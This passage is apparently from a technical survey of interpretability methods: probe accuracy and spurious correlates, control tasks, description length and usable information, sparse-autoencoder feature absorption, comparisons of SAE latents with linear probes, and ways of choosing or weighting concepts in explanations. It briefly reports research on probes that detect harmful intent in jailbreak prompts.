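Probe accuracy was misleading too. On the clean Multi-NLI classifier, a probe for negation scored about 50% when κ was 0.5, which gave no sign that the activations encoded negation. The probe's accuracy rose with κ because contradiction became a good clue to negation. A researcher with only the correlated data would have reported that the model represents negation.

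These final accuracies come after about twenty rounds of deletion, and a careful analyst would stop sooner. On the synthetic sentences with κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh round. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before the deletion. The damage is partly due to keeping the classifier fixed while its inputs change. When Kumar and colleagues retrained it after every round, accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

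They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe can't recover the concept. On Multi-NLI, this made the classifier less dependent on negation, but negation still had a substantial effect. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. Adversarial removal also made some clean classifiers start using the concept. Making the probe fail is a poor goal here because the task features predict the concept with an accuracy of κ even when no concept features remain.

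To measure how far a classifier *f* depends on a correlated property, Kumar and colleagues define the spuriousness score:

ψ(f) = |1 − A(f)/A*|

A(f) is the accuracy of *f* on the minority examples, where the usual correlation fails. On Multi-NLI, these are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. A* is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the correlation, measured on the same examples. For a negation probe, this reference classifier is a probe trained on examples that all have the same task label. If the probe classifies 45% of the minority examples correctly and the reference classifies 90% correctly, the score is 0.5.

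On the synthetic sentences, the probes' scores came close to 1 in the early rounds of deletion, which means the probes misclassified nearly all of the minority examples. The score is simple to compute if both labels are available, but its reliability depends on the reference. Because the score uses an absolute value, a probe that does better than the reference also counts as spurious. Kumar and colleagues checked the score against the effect of changing the sentence length and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.95, although the reported p-values imply only about six data points for each.

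### How much does the probe learn by itself?

Researchers had already developed several ways to judge whether a probe's success reflects the representation or the probe's own learning. These methods were designed for a different problem, probes powerful enough to memorise their labels, which limits what they can detect here.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

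| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

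How to interpret the control is debatable. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method scored 74.5% on random tags and so looked less selective than the other methods, although another test in the same study had shown the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. Representations encode which word they belong to, which makes the random tags easier to learn.

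For negation, selectivity fails as a check because the mixed probe does not memorise anything. It is linear and relies on a feature that the activations contain. It would score poorly on random labels, while the correlation between negation and contradiction raises its score on the real labels, so its selectivity could be excellent.

A control can help test whether a probe relies on a suspected correlate if it preserves that correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One of its controls preserves the link between position and success by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed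 this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

On Multi-NLI, the equivalent control would be to shuffle the negation labels among the contradictions and, separately, among the other pairs. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only that contradictions tend to have negation words. If the real probe did no better than this one, it would have learned only the task. But the mixed probe in the four-point example would easily beat this control, because half of its weight is on the right feature.

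#### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver also needs the probe. In one version, the sender transmits the probe's weights, and those bits count toward the total. In the other, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next batch, so labels take more bits to send when the pattern takes many examples to learn.

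On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the batch method needed 302 kilobits to encode the random tags and only 173 for the real ones, so description length showed a regularity that was not visible from accuracy. On the next layer, the random tags needed 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov also found that description length depends less on the choice of probe than accuracy does, which removes the need to search for a selective probe.

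But a correlate is also a regularity, and description length may even favour the mixed probe if the task feature has a larger margin. To score each of the four examples at least 1 in the right direction, the clean probe needs a weight vector of length 1, while the mixed probe needs one of only 0.71. A code that uses more bits for larger weights would therefore give the mixed probe a shorter description. A code that uses fewer bits for zero weights could favour the clean probe, but only if the network represents the concept and the task in separate coordinates.

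#### Usable information

Xu and colleagues introduced the third measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). An encrypted message holds information that a reader without the key can't use, so they define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that the best predictor in V has without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that the best predictor has with X. Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. This helps explain how a linear probe can read a class from a network's last layers more easily than the concepts the class depends on, since the network has put the information about the class into a form the probe can use.

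The bed example suggested conditioning on the class, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of usable information that does this. For negation, the class is the contradiction label. Suppose half of the sentence pairs contain negation words and κ is 0.9. The table compares two hypothetical sets of activations. A linear probe can read only contradiction from the first set, but can read both contradiction and negation perfectly from the second.

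| Measure for negation | Only contradiction readable | Both readable |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Description length per label, with unlimited data | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Usable information | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Usable information beyond the contradiction label | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

Only the conditional measure shows that the activations in the left column contain no information about negation beyond what contradiction implies. The first three rows suggest that they contain a good deal. In practice, the conditional measure should condition on the model's graded score for contradiction as well as the label, because pairs with negation words may score higher than other pairs with the same label.

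Conditional information can show that a representation contains the concept, but not whether a particular probe detects the concept alone or mixes it with the task. In the right-hand column, both kinds of probe could reach 100%. To distinguish them, one has to change the task feature and see whether the probe's score changes.

### Probes of newer language models

Probes for more abstract concepts face the same problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes meant to detect true statements failed on negated ones, possibly because they had learned properties that correlated with truth in their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes for learners' language proficiency, whose average agreement with human grades fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on new collections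 of texts, only 0.043 above a simple baseline. The paper suggests that the probes had relied on language and topic. But performance on new data can fall for many reasons, so neither result shows what the probes had learned.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tests for specific correlates by editing the text. Klein studied four concept-correlate pairs in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair, Klein trained 70 kinds of linear probe on data in which the concept and correlate agreed 90% of the time. Each edit changed only the correlate, for example by rewriting what a restaurant review says about the food but not its opinion of the service. Two other language models checked the edits, and Klein used the replacement of neutral words with synonyms as a placebo.

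Sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after the edit, divided by the gap between its average scores for texts with and without the concept. A sensitivity of 0 means the edit has no net effect, and 1 means it shifts the score as much as changing the concept itself. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

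| Concept | Correlate | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Changing what a review says about the food could thus move a "service" score most of the way to the score for the opposite opinion, even for one of the most accurate probes. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't solve the problem, because the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the data and model.

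Negation had the weakest effect of the four correlates, even though it is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%). The first person is about equally common in both, yet with the same artificial correlation in training, the typical probe was two to three times as sensitive to it as to negation. Klein concludes that probes pick up a correlate because of their training data, whether or not it is associated with the concept elsewhere.

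Training on balanced data removed most of the net effect, which supports this. Balance did not help in the four-point example, but that example depends entirely on the points nearest the boundary, while most of Klein's probes, such as those based on class averages or penalised regression, take more of the data into account. On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, balancing reduced the net effect to a median of 0.07, but food edits still moved individual scores up or down by 0.25, compared with 0.06 for the smaller placebo edits.

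The edits are the weakest part of the study. Removing a negation can strengthen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", and two other language models classified 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as changing the meaning or breaking the text. The small figures for negation are therefore less certain than the large ones for food. For the restaurant reviews, people wrote the edits and labelled the results, and 94% of the accepted edits were correct by those labels.

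Klein also added a kind of probe that is trained after the correlate's average direction is removed from the activations. Klein then selected probes by their AUC on texts where the concept and correlate disagree, the same minority examples that the spuriousness score uses. Sensitivity fell in every setting, by 0.04 to 0.34, and average AUC fell by at most 0.007. The procedure requires labels for the correlate, so it protects only against correlates that someone has thought of. When a probe is used to explain a prediction, the predicted class is an obvious correlate to label.

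## First letters of words: language-model features that miss their own concept

A probe can detect only concepts that someone has labeled, and Klein's correction for correlates requires labels for the correlates too. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), from which De Santis and colleagues derived their bird concepts, train without labels, and researchers name the features afterward. But a feature can fail to detect the concept it is named after, even when the model handles that concept well. The first letters of words are a good test case because a word's spelling determines its label.

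An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. From the activations *a* it computes the latents *f*, and from these a reconstruction *â*:

f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

In the simplest version, σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few dozen latents respond to a typical word.

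A person or a language model usually names a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. These texts show what the latent responds to, but not the cases where it should have been active and wasn't.

### The word "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) had the language model Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The model is good at this task. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They then searched public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. One or two latents usually stood out for each letter, but no SAE matched the probes' F1 scores.

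In one SAE, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. If it never activated on words with other initials, this score would mean it misses 32% of S-words.

Latent 6510 is inactive on some words that start with S, including "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does for other words.

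Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time. They measured how far the model's raw score for "S" fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took away the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

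Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. An explanation that lists the active latents would mention the word "short" but not its first letter, although the first-letter part of latent 1085 produces the answer. A reader who relied on latent 6510 would wrongly conclude from its inactivity that the model had not detected the S.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, a more benign effect in which several latents divide a concept in a recognisable way. In one SAE, one latent responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and another to words that start with a capital "L". A reader who finds both can combine them, but the words that the "starts with S" latent misses follow no obvious rule.

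### Why training produces absorption

Absorption happens because the SAE is penalised for activity and "short" always starts with S. Suppose *s* and *t* are perpendicular directions of length 1, standing for "starts with S" and "short". Other S-words have the activations s, and "short" has s + t. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents whose directions depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Direction it responds to | Direction it adds |
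|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δt | s |
| "Short" | t | t + δs |

For "short", the first latent has activity 1 − δ and the second has activity 1. Together they add (1 − δ)s + t + δs = s + t, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If *q* is the share of inputs that are "short" and *p* the share that are other S-words, the average activity is

p + q(2 − δ)

The total activity for "short" is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". The proof lets the direction t + δs grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction. If every added direction must have length 1, the total falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41) instead of to 1, so absorption still reduces the penalty.

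In a simulation with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present. When the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time, the general latent still responded to the two together, but its activity dropped from 1.00 to 0.67.

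Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They found more of it in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same trend. Allowing more latents to be active at once makes first-letter latents miss fewer words, but they also respond to more words that start with other letters.

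Like first letters, many concepts used in explanations are implied by more specific concepts. Every bed is a piece of furniture, so a "furniture" latent could be inactive for beds if the SAE also has a "bed" latent.

### Single latents against simple probes

In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods of concept detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the published names of SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly detected it. For each concept, a language model wrote texts with the concept, texts without it, and difficult cases that used a related word in another sense. Methods that need labels received 144 training examples per concept.

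| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE latent that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 |
| SAE latent named after the concept | 0.695 |

The named latents did badly, but choosing a latent by its performance on the labelled examples closed 90% of the gap to the best method. So for many concepts, the SAE had a fairly good detector with a different name. Wu and colleagues partly blame automatic naming, which tends to favour individual words over abstract ideas. The good result for word counts shows that the test was also fairly easy, since a method could score above 0.9 by recognising a concept's typical vocabulary.

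*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* gives another reason to distrust automatic names. It reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A high average score therefore does not show that the latents represent anything the model has learned.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, gave SAEs a better chance by combining latents. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They then compared several methods on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. This procedure selected SAE probes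 for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them as an option made the results slightly worse on average.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when examples were scarce, classes unbalanced or labels wrong, because a probe using a few meaningful latents might overfit less. They found no average benefit in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the eight latents most associated with the phrase included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024.

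At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. The labels depended on what the user wanted, not on whether the model refused, so a probe that only detected the model's decision to refuse would fail on successful jailbreaks.

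Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data, and although about 20 together could, they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority after these and similar results elsewhere.

The SAEs also helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before making the comparison. A linear probe might otherwise have relied on them without anyone noticing. Latents can suggest correlates that researchers would not have thought to label, although Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find such problems too.

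### Results from 2026

Single latents still do worse than probes in most later comparisons. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) tested both on two common structures, helices and strands, in a model that predicts protein structures. A linear probe had an F1 of 0.85 for helices and 0.82 for strands, while the best latents had 0.73 and 0.51. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in estimating a particle's direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no latent passed the validation tests for that concept. The comparison favors probes because they learn from labels and can combine every dimension of the activations.

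Much of the missing information is still in the SAE. A probe trained on all the protein model's latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the main part of the model, and about 82% in a later part. *SAE-Audit* (2026) predicted clinical trial outcomes from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter language model. A probe on the named latents was as accurate as one on the full activations.

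However, that probe used the latents' graded activity. A second probe used only whether each named concept was present. This made its explanations exact but its predictions less accurate. As with concept bottleneck models, the graded scores may contain information that the names leave out.

SAEs can also lose information altogether. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations.

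It is hard to tell how much an SAE misses in a language model because no one has a list of the model's true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generated activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features occurred only together with more general ones. Supervised probes reached an F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Every feature was present as a direction, so the shortfall comes from the SAE.

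Even 0.88 is a generous figure for the SAE, because it is an average over latents, each scored on the feature it matches best. With 4,096 latents, the average leaves out at least three quarters of the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a different synthetic test.

Better reconstruction has not solved this. Kantamneni's group reports in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately but do not make better probes in difficult conditions. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in the synthetic benchmark despite poor reconstruction. They are trained to reconstruct activations from small subsets of their latents as well as the full set, which tends to preserve latents for general concepts. Researchers now use first letters to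 test other designs, including those in *Tree SAE* (2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

Even a high detection score would not establish what a latent represents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, related tools that use sparse features to imitate a layer's computation. Transcoders detected particular pairs of consecutive words better than the model's ordinary neurons did, but the neurons already had a mean AUC of 0.988, which left little room for improvement. The paper also warns that sparse probes can be accurate even if the selected features do not represent the concept.

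A method that detects a concept well can still be poor at controlling it. Wu and colleagues added each method's direction to the activations to make the model write about the concept, and rated the results from 0 to 2. Linear probes, among the best detectors, scored 0.098, below the SAE's 0.165. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at this task.

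So a simple probe remains the better choice for detecting a known concept when labels are available. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that no one has labelled, provided someone checks what their latents miss.

### An easy feature and a hard one

An SAE may also miss a concept because the concept accounts for little of the variance in the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature is the value of one input, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. In one network they describe, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%, even though the two features are independent and equally common.

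The researchers then examined the layer just before the outputs. To measure how strongly it represents a feature, they predicted the activations φ from the feature's value *y* by linear regression and calculated

R² = 1 − E‖Wy − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²

where E is the average over inputs, W holds the regression weights, and φ has its mean subtracted. R² is the share of the variance that the feature explains.

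The network used the hard feature despite its small share of the variance. The researchers took the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and with it absent. By adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference, they could reverse the network's hard answer on every test input without changing its easy answer. The same procedure worked for the easy feature but needed a larger change. A concept's small share of the variance is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

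Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance. When the researchers kept only the top two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than guesses. The hard answers improved only when at least four components were kept. A linear probe with enough labelled examples would not miss the hard feature, because the network's own output layer is a linear classifier on these activations and gets that feature right every time.

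Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may share the bias, since their training rewards them for reconstructing variance. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained themselves left between 11% and 26% of the variance unexplained. An SAE of similar quality could entirely omit a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance.

The imbalance depends on frequency as well as difficulty. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. Training the hard feature first only narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared when the researchers also counted the variance explained by every pattern of that feature's four inputs.

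The bias can also favour harder features. In one type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance in the network's representations than its colour did, although the network learned colour first. Small networks trained with a common optimiser (Adam) and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, also slightly favoured the harder feature. A simple correction for difficulty would therefore not work for every model.

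If a scene classifier used both wall colour and beds, and wall colour was easier to compute, an explanation based on variance would probably feature wall colour and might leave out beds. The explanation could be correct about wall colour but would be incomplete. Restricting the vocabulary to easily learned concepts would add a second bias in the same direction.

### Three reasons for a missed concept

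When a latent fails to detect a concept, the model may lack the concept, the model may store it in another form, or the SAE may have split it among several latents. Comparing different detectors helps tell these cases apart.

| Cause | Linear probe on the activations | Best single latent | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The model stores it in another form | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
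| The SAE splits it | Succeeds | Misses cases | Succeeds |

First letters and protein strands fit the last row. If the linear probe succeeds but the probe on all latents fails, the SAE has probably discarded the information instead of splitting it.

Probes alone cannot distinguish the first two rows, so researchers have to look at the model's behaviour. The raw inputs to Lampinen's networks contain everything needed to compute the hard feature, but none of the four relevant inputs correlates with the answer by itself, so a logistic regression on the raw inputs would do no better than chance. Changing one of the four inputs reverses the network's answer, which shows that the network extracts the feature from them. If changing a concept in the input never affected any output, the model might lack the concept or represent it without using it.

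The case of harmful intent is harder to classify. Smith and colleagues consider it possible either that the SAE failed to learn a concept that the model represents, or that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many other concepts into a useful direction. The probe's accuracy fits both explanations, because a probe can assemble a property that the model never computes. The synthetic benchmark shows that SAEs miss concepts even under favourable conditions, but it does not show that this happened with harmful intent.

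The remedy depends on why the concept is hard to detect. If the model lacks the concept, it does not belong in an explanation of how the model works. If the model stores the concept in another form, the researcher needs a nonlinear probe, and then an intervention to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. If the SAE has split the concept, the researcher can replace the single latent with a linear probe or with the whole group of latents. For "starts with S", that group could include a separate latent for every absorbed word.

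## Bee identification: choosing and weighting concepts by how well they are detected

Anyone who explains a model's predictions has to decide whether to use concepts that are hard to detect. A small vocabulary for bees makes the options easy to compare. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), expert rules use four concepts to sort photographs of bees into three groups.

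| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
| Bumble bee | Fuzzy body, no dense hair on the hind legs |
| Hairy leg bee | Fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs |
| Green metallic sweat bee | Green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body, no dense hair on the hind legs |

The rules were made for this task and are not a general guide to bees. Mirhaji and colleagues used features from 12 pretrained image networks. For each network, they trained a classifier for the three groups and a linear detector for each concept. Across networks, detector accuracy ranged from 81% to 99% for fuzzy bodies, 65% to 96% for dense leg hair, 70% to 98% for pollen, and 50% to 99% for green heads.

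### Accuracy cut-offs

The simplest rule is to drop every concept whose detector falls below a fixed accuracy. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) applies this rule in a method that explains misclassified images. If a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, the method looks for a few concepts, such as stripes, that would correct the prediction if added to the activations or removed from them. Abid and colleagues trained detectors for 170 concepts, each on 100 images with the concept and 100 without. They discarded those with a validation accuracy below 0.7, which left 168. They say they chose this threshold because it "works well empirically".

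An accuracy of 70% is a low threshold, because most detections of a rare concept could still be false alarms. Whether a concept reaches it also depends on the amount of training data. Abid and colleagues found that accuracies rose as they added examples, so a concept can fall short because the analyst had too few photographs, even if the network has learned it.

Of the 48 bee detectors (four for each of 12 networks), 45 would pass the cut-off. One that would fail is the detector for dense leg hair on a network called SigLIP 2, which has an accuracy of 64.7%. Without that concept, the rules for bumble bees and hairy leg bees both reduce to "fuzzy body", so the remaining concepts cannot distinguish the two groups. The classifier can, however, since it sorted 71.7% of 8,125 photographs correctly. The three groups are about equally common, so a classifier that could not tell bumble bees from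 hairy leg bees would be right at most 67% of the time. Something in the network's features separates the two groups, whether or not it is leg hair, and the remaining concepts do not describe it. The same cut-off would have removed HasKnees from the explanations of the cartoon robots, although many of their labels depended on it.

Removing a concept also leaves no visible gap in the explanation, because other concepts take its place. Abid and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which every dog was in snow. It recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere. When the vocabulary included "snow", the method ranked it among the top three concepts for every mistake they tested. Without "snow", the top five were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. Abid and colleagues see such substitutes as useful hints, and "mountain" is one. But a reader who didn't know that "snow"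 was missing might investigate an unrelated concept, such as headlights.

### Filters for automatically generated concepts

LF-CBM, the label-free model from the experiments on celebrity faces, needs stricter concept selection because a language model writes its vocabulary. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) apply five filters in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. The table shows the filters' effect on 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of animals and vehicles.

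| Reason for removal | Cut-off | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | More than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | Cosine similarity above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
| Too similar to another concept | Cosine similarity above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "a street" | 154 |
| Not found in the images | Mean of the five highest CLIP scores below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
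| Poorly reproduced from the network's features | Similarity to CLIP's scores below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

The last two filters test detection using CLIP's scores instead of human labels. "Legs" failed even though CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures of horses and deer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to such low-resolution images.

The filter for class names is the only one meant to prevent circular explanations. When Oikarinen and colleagues switched off all the filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". The filter removes such concepts, but it compares only words. A detector called "whiskers" that had copied the score for "cat" would pass, because the two words are different enough. With bees, the filter might also remove a legitimate concept such as "hairy legs", which is close to the name "hairy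 leg bee" but is the feature that distinguishes the group from bumble bees.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cut-offs mainly by trial and error. Accuracy doesn't help set them, because the CIFAR-10 model was right 86.3% of the time with all the filters and 86.6% without any.

### A cut-off that depends on the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues use a relative threshold, recommending only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule can exclude a set of weak detectors that jointly determine the prediction, and it can admit a concept that is easy to learn but irrelevant, such as "shanties" for an indoor store.

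Another practical difficulty with the bees is that the result depends on which photographs are used to test the classifier. On the best network, Swin-B, the four concept detectors have accuracies between 95.7% and 99.3%. All four are more accurate than the classifier is on the full set of 8,125 photographs, where it is right 94.7% of the time. None is as accurate as the classifier is on the subset of 600 that Mirhaji and colleagues used to test explanations, where it is right 99.7% of the time. Neither comparison is fair, because the concept detectors were tested on other photographs and choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among three. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using normalised average precision, but the outcome still depends on the images used to test the concepts and the classes.

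### Shrinking the importance of noisy concepts

Instead of admitting or excluding a concept, an analyst can give it less weight the worse its detector is. Piratla and colleagues do this in a method called U-ACE (for "uncertainty-aware concept explanations"). Like several earlier methods, it approximates a model's class score by a weighted sum of concept scores and treats the weights as the explanation. The difference is that each concept score comes with an estimate of its noise. U-ACE chooses the weights vₖ that minimise

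Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ vₖmₖ(xᵢ))² + λ Σₖ εₖ²vₖ²

Here yᵢ is the model's class score for image xᵢ, mₖ(xᵢ) is the score for concept k, εₖ is the concept's average noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favors weights that reproduce the class scores, and the second penalizes large weights on noisy concepts. Piratla and colleagues derive this penalty by requiring that noise in the concept scores hardly change the sum. They express this requirement as a Bayesian prior that keeps the weights of noisy concepts close to zero.

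Piratla and colleagues use two angles to estimate the noise without human labels. The angle θ lies between CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase, so cos θ is CLIP's concept score. The angle α measures how badly the explained model's activations reproduce CLIP's scores for that phrase across all the images. The concept score is then cos θ cos α, and its noise is sin θ sin α. Suppose CLIP's score for "fuzzy body" is 0.25. If the activations reproduce CLIP's scores well, with cos α = 0.9, the concept score is 0.23 and the noise is 0.42. If the match is poor, with cos α = 0.5, the score falls to 0.13 and the noise doubles to 0.84. A concept therefore counts as noisy when the activations reproduce CLIP's scores poorly, even if CLIP is wrong. Piratla and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for gaps in CLIP's knowledge.

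#### From 1 to 0.25

The effect on a single concept is easy to calculate. Let the class score be w·x, where x is the input and w a fixed direction. The analyst's estimate of the concept direction has mean u and an error of variance σ² in each dimension. If the dimensions of x are independent and have variance 1, giving the concept an importance v leaves a mean squared error of ‖w − vu‖². Adding the penalty λσ²v² and setting the derivative to zero gives

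v = u·w / (u·u + λσ²)

Piratla and colleagues prove this approximate result for U-ACE. Suppose that u and w are the same direction and have length 1, so that u·w = u·u = 1. The model's class score is then exactly the concept score. The importance is 1 without noise and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 when λσ² = 3. It falls by three quarters because the analyst knows the direction less well, even though the model depends on the concept as much as before.

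The shrinkage protects against irrelevant concepts looking important by chance. In the same setting, an ordinary regression gives each irrelevant concept a random importance around zero. If that importance has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the one relevant concept has an importance of 1, each irrelevant concept has a 97.7% chance of ranking below the relevant one. With 50 irrelevant concepts, the chance that all of them rank below it is 32%, and this chance falls exponentially as the vocabulary grows. U-ACE instead gives the irrelevant concepts an importance near zero.

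Shrinkage does not protect against copied concepts, and it can favour a copy over the real concept. Piratla and colleagues illustrate their theorem with an ideal concept whose direction equals the class direction and has almost no noise. A "fuzzy body" detector that had copied "bumble bee" would fit this description exactly and receive the full importance of 1. A detector that responded to fuzz but had noisier training data would receive less.

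#### Experiments with U-ACE

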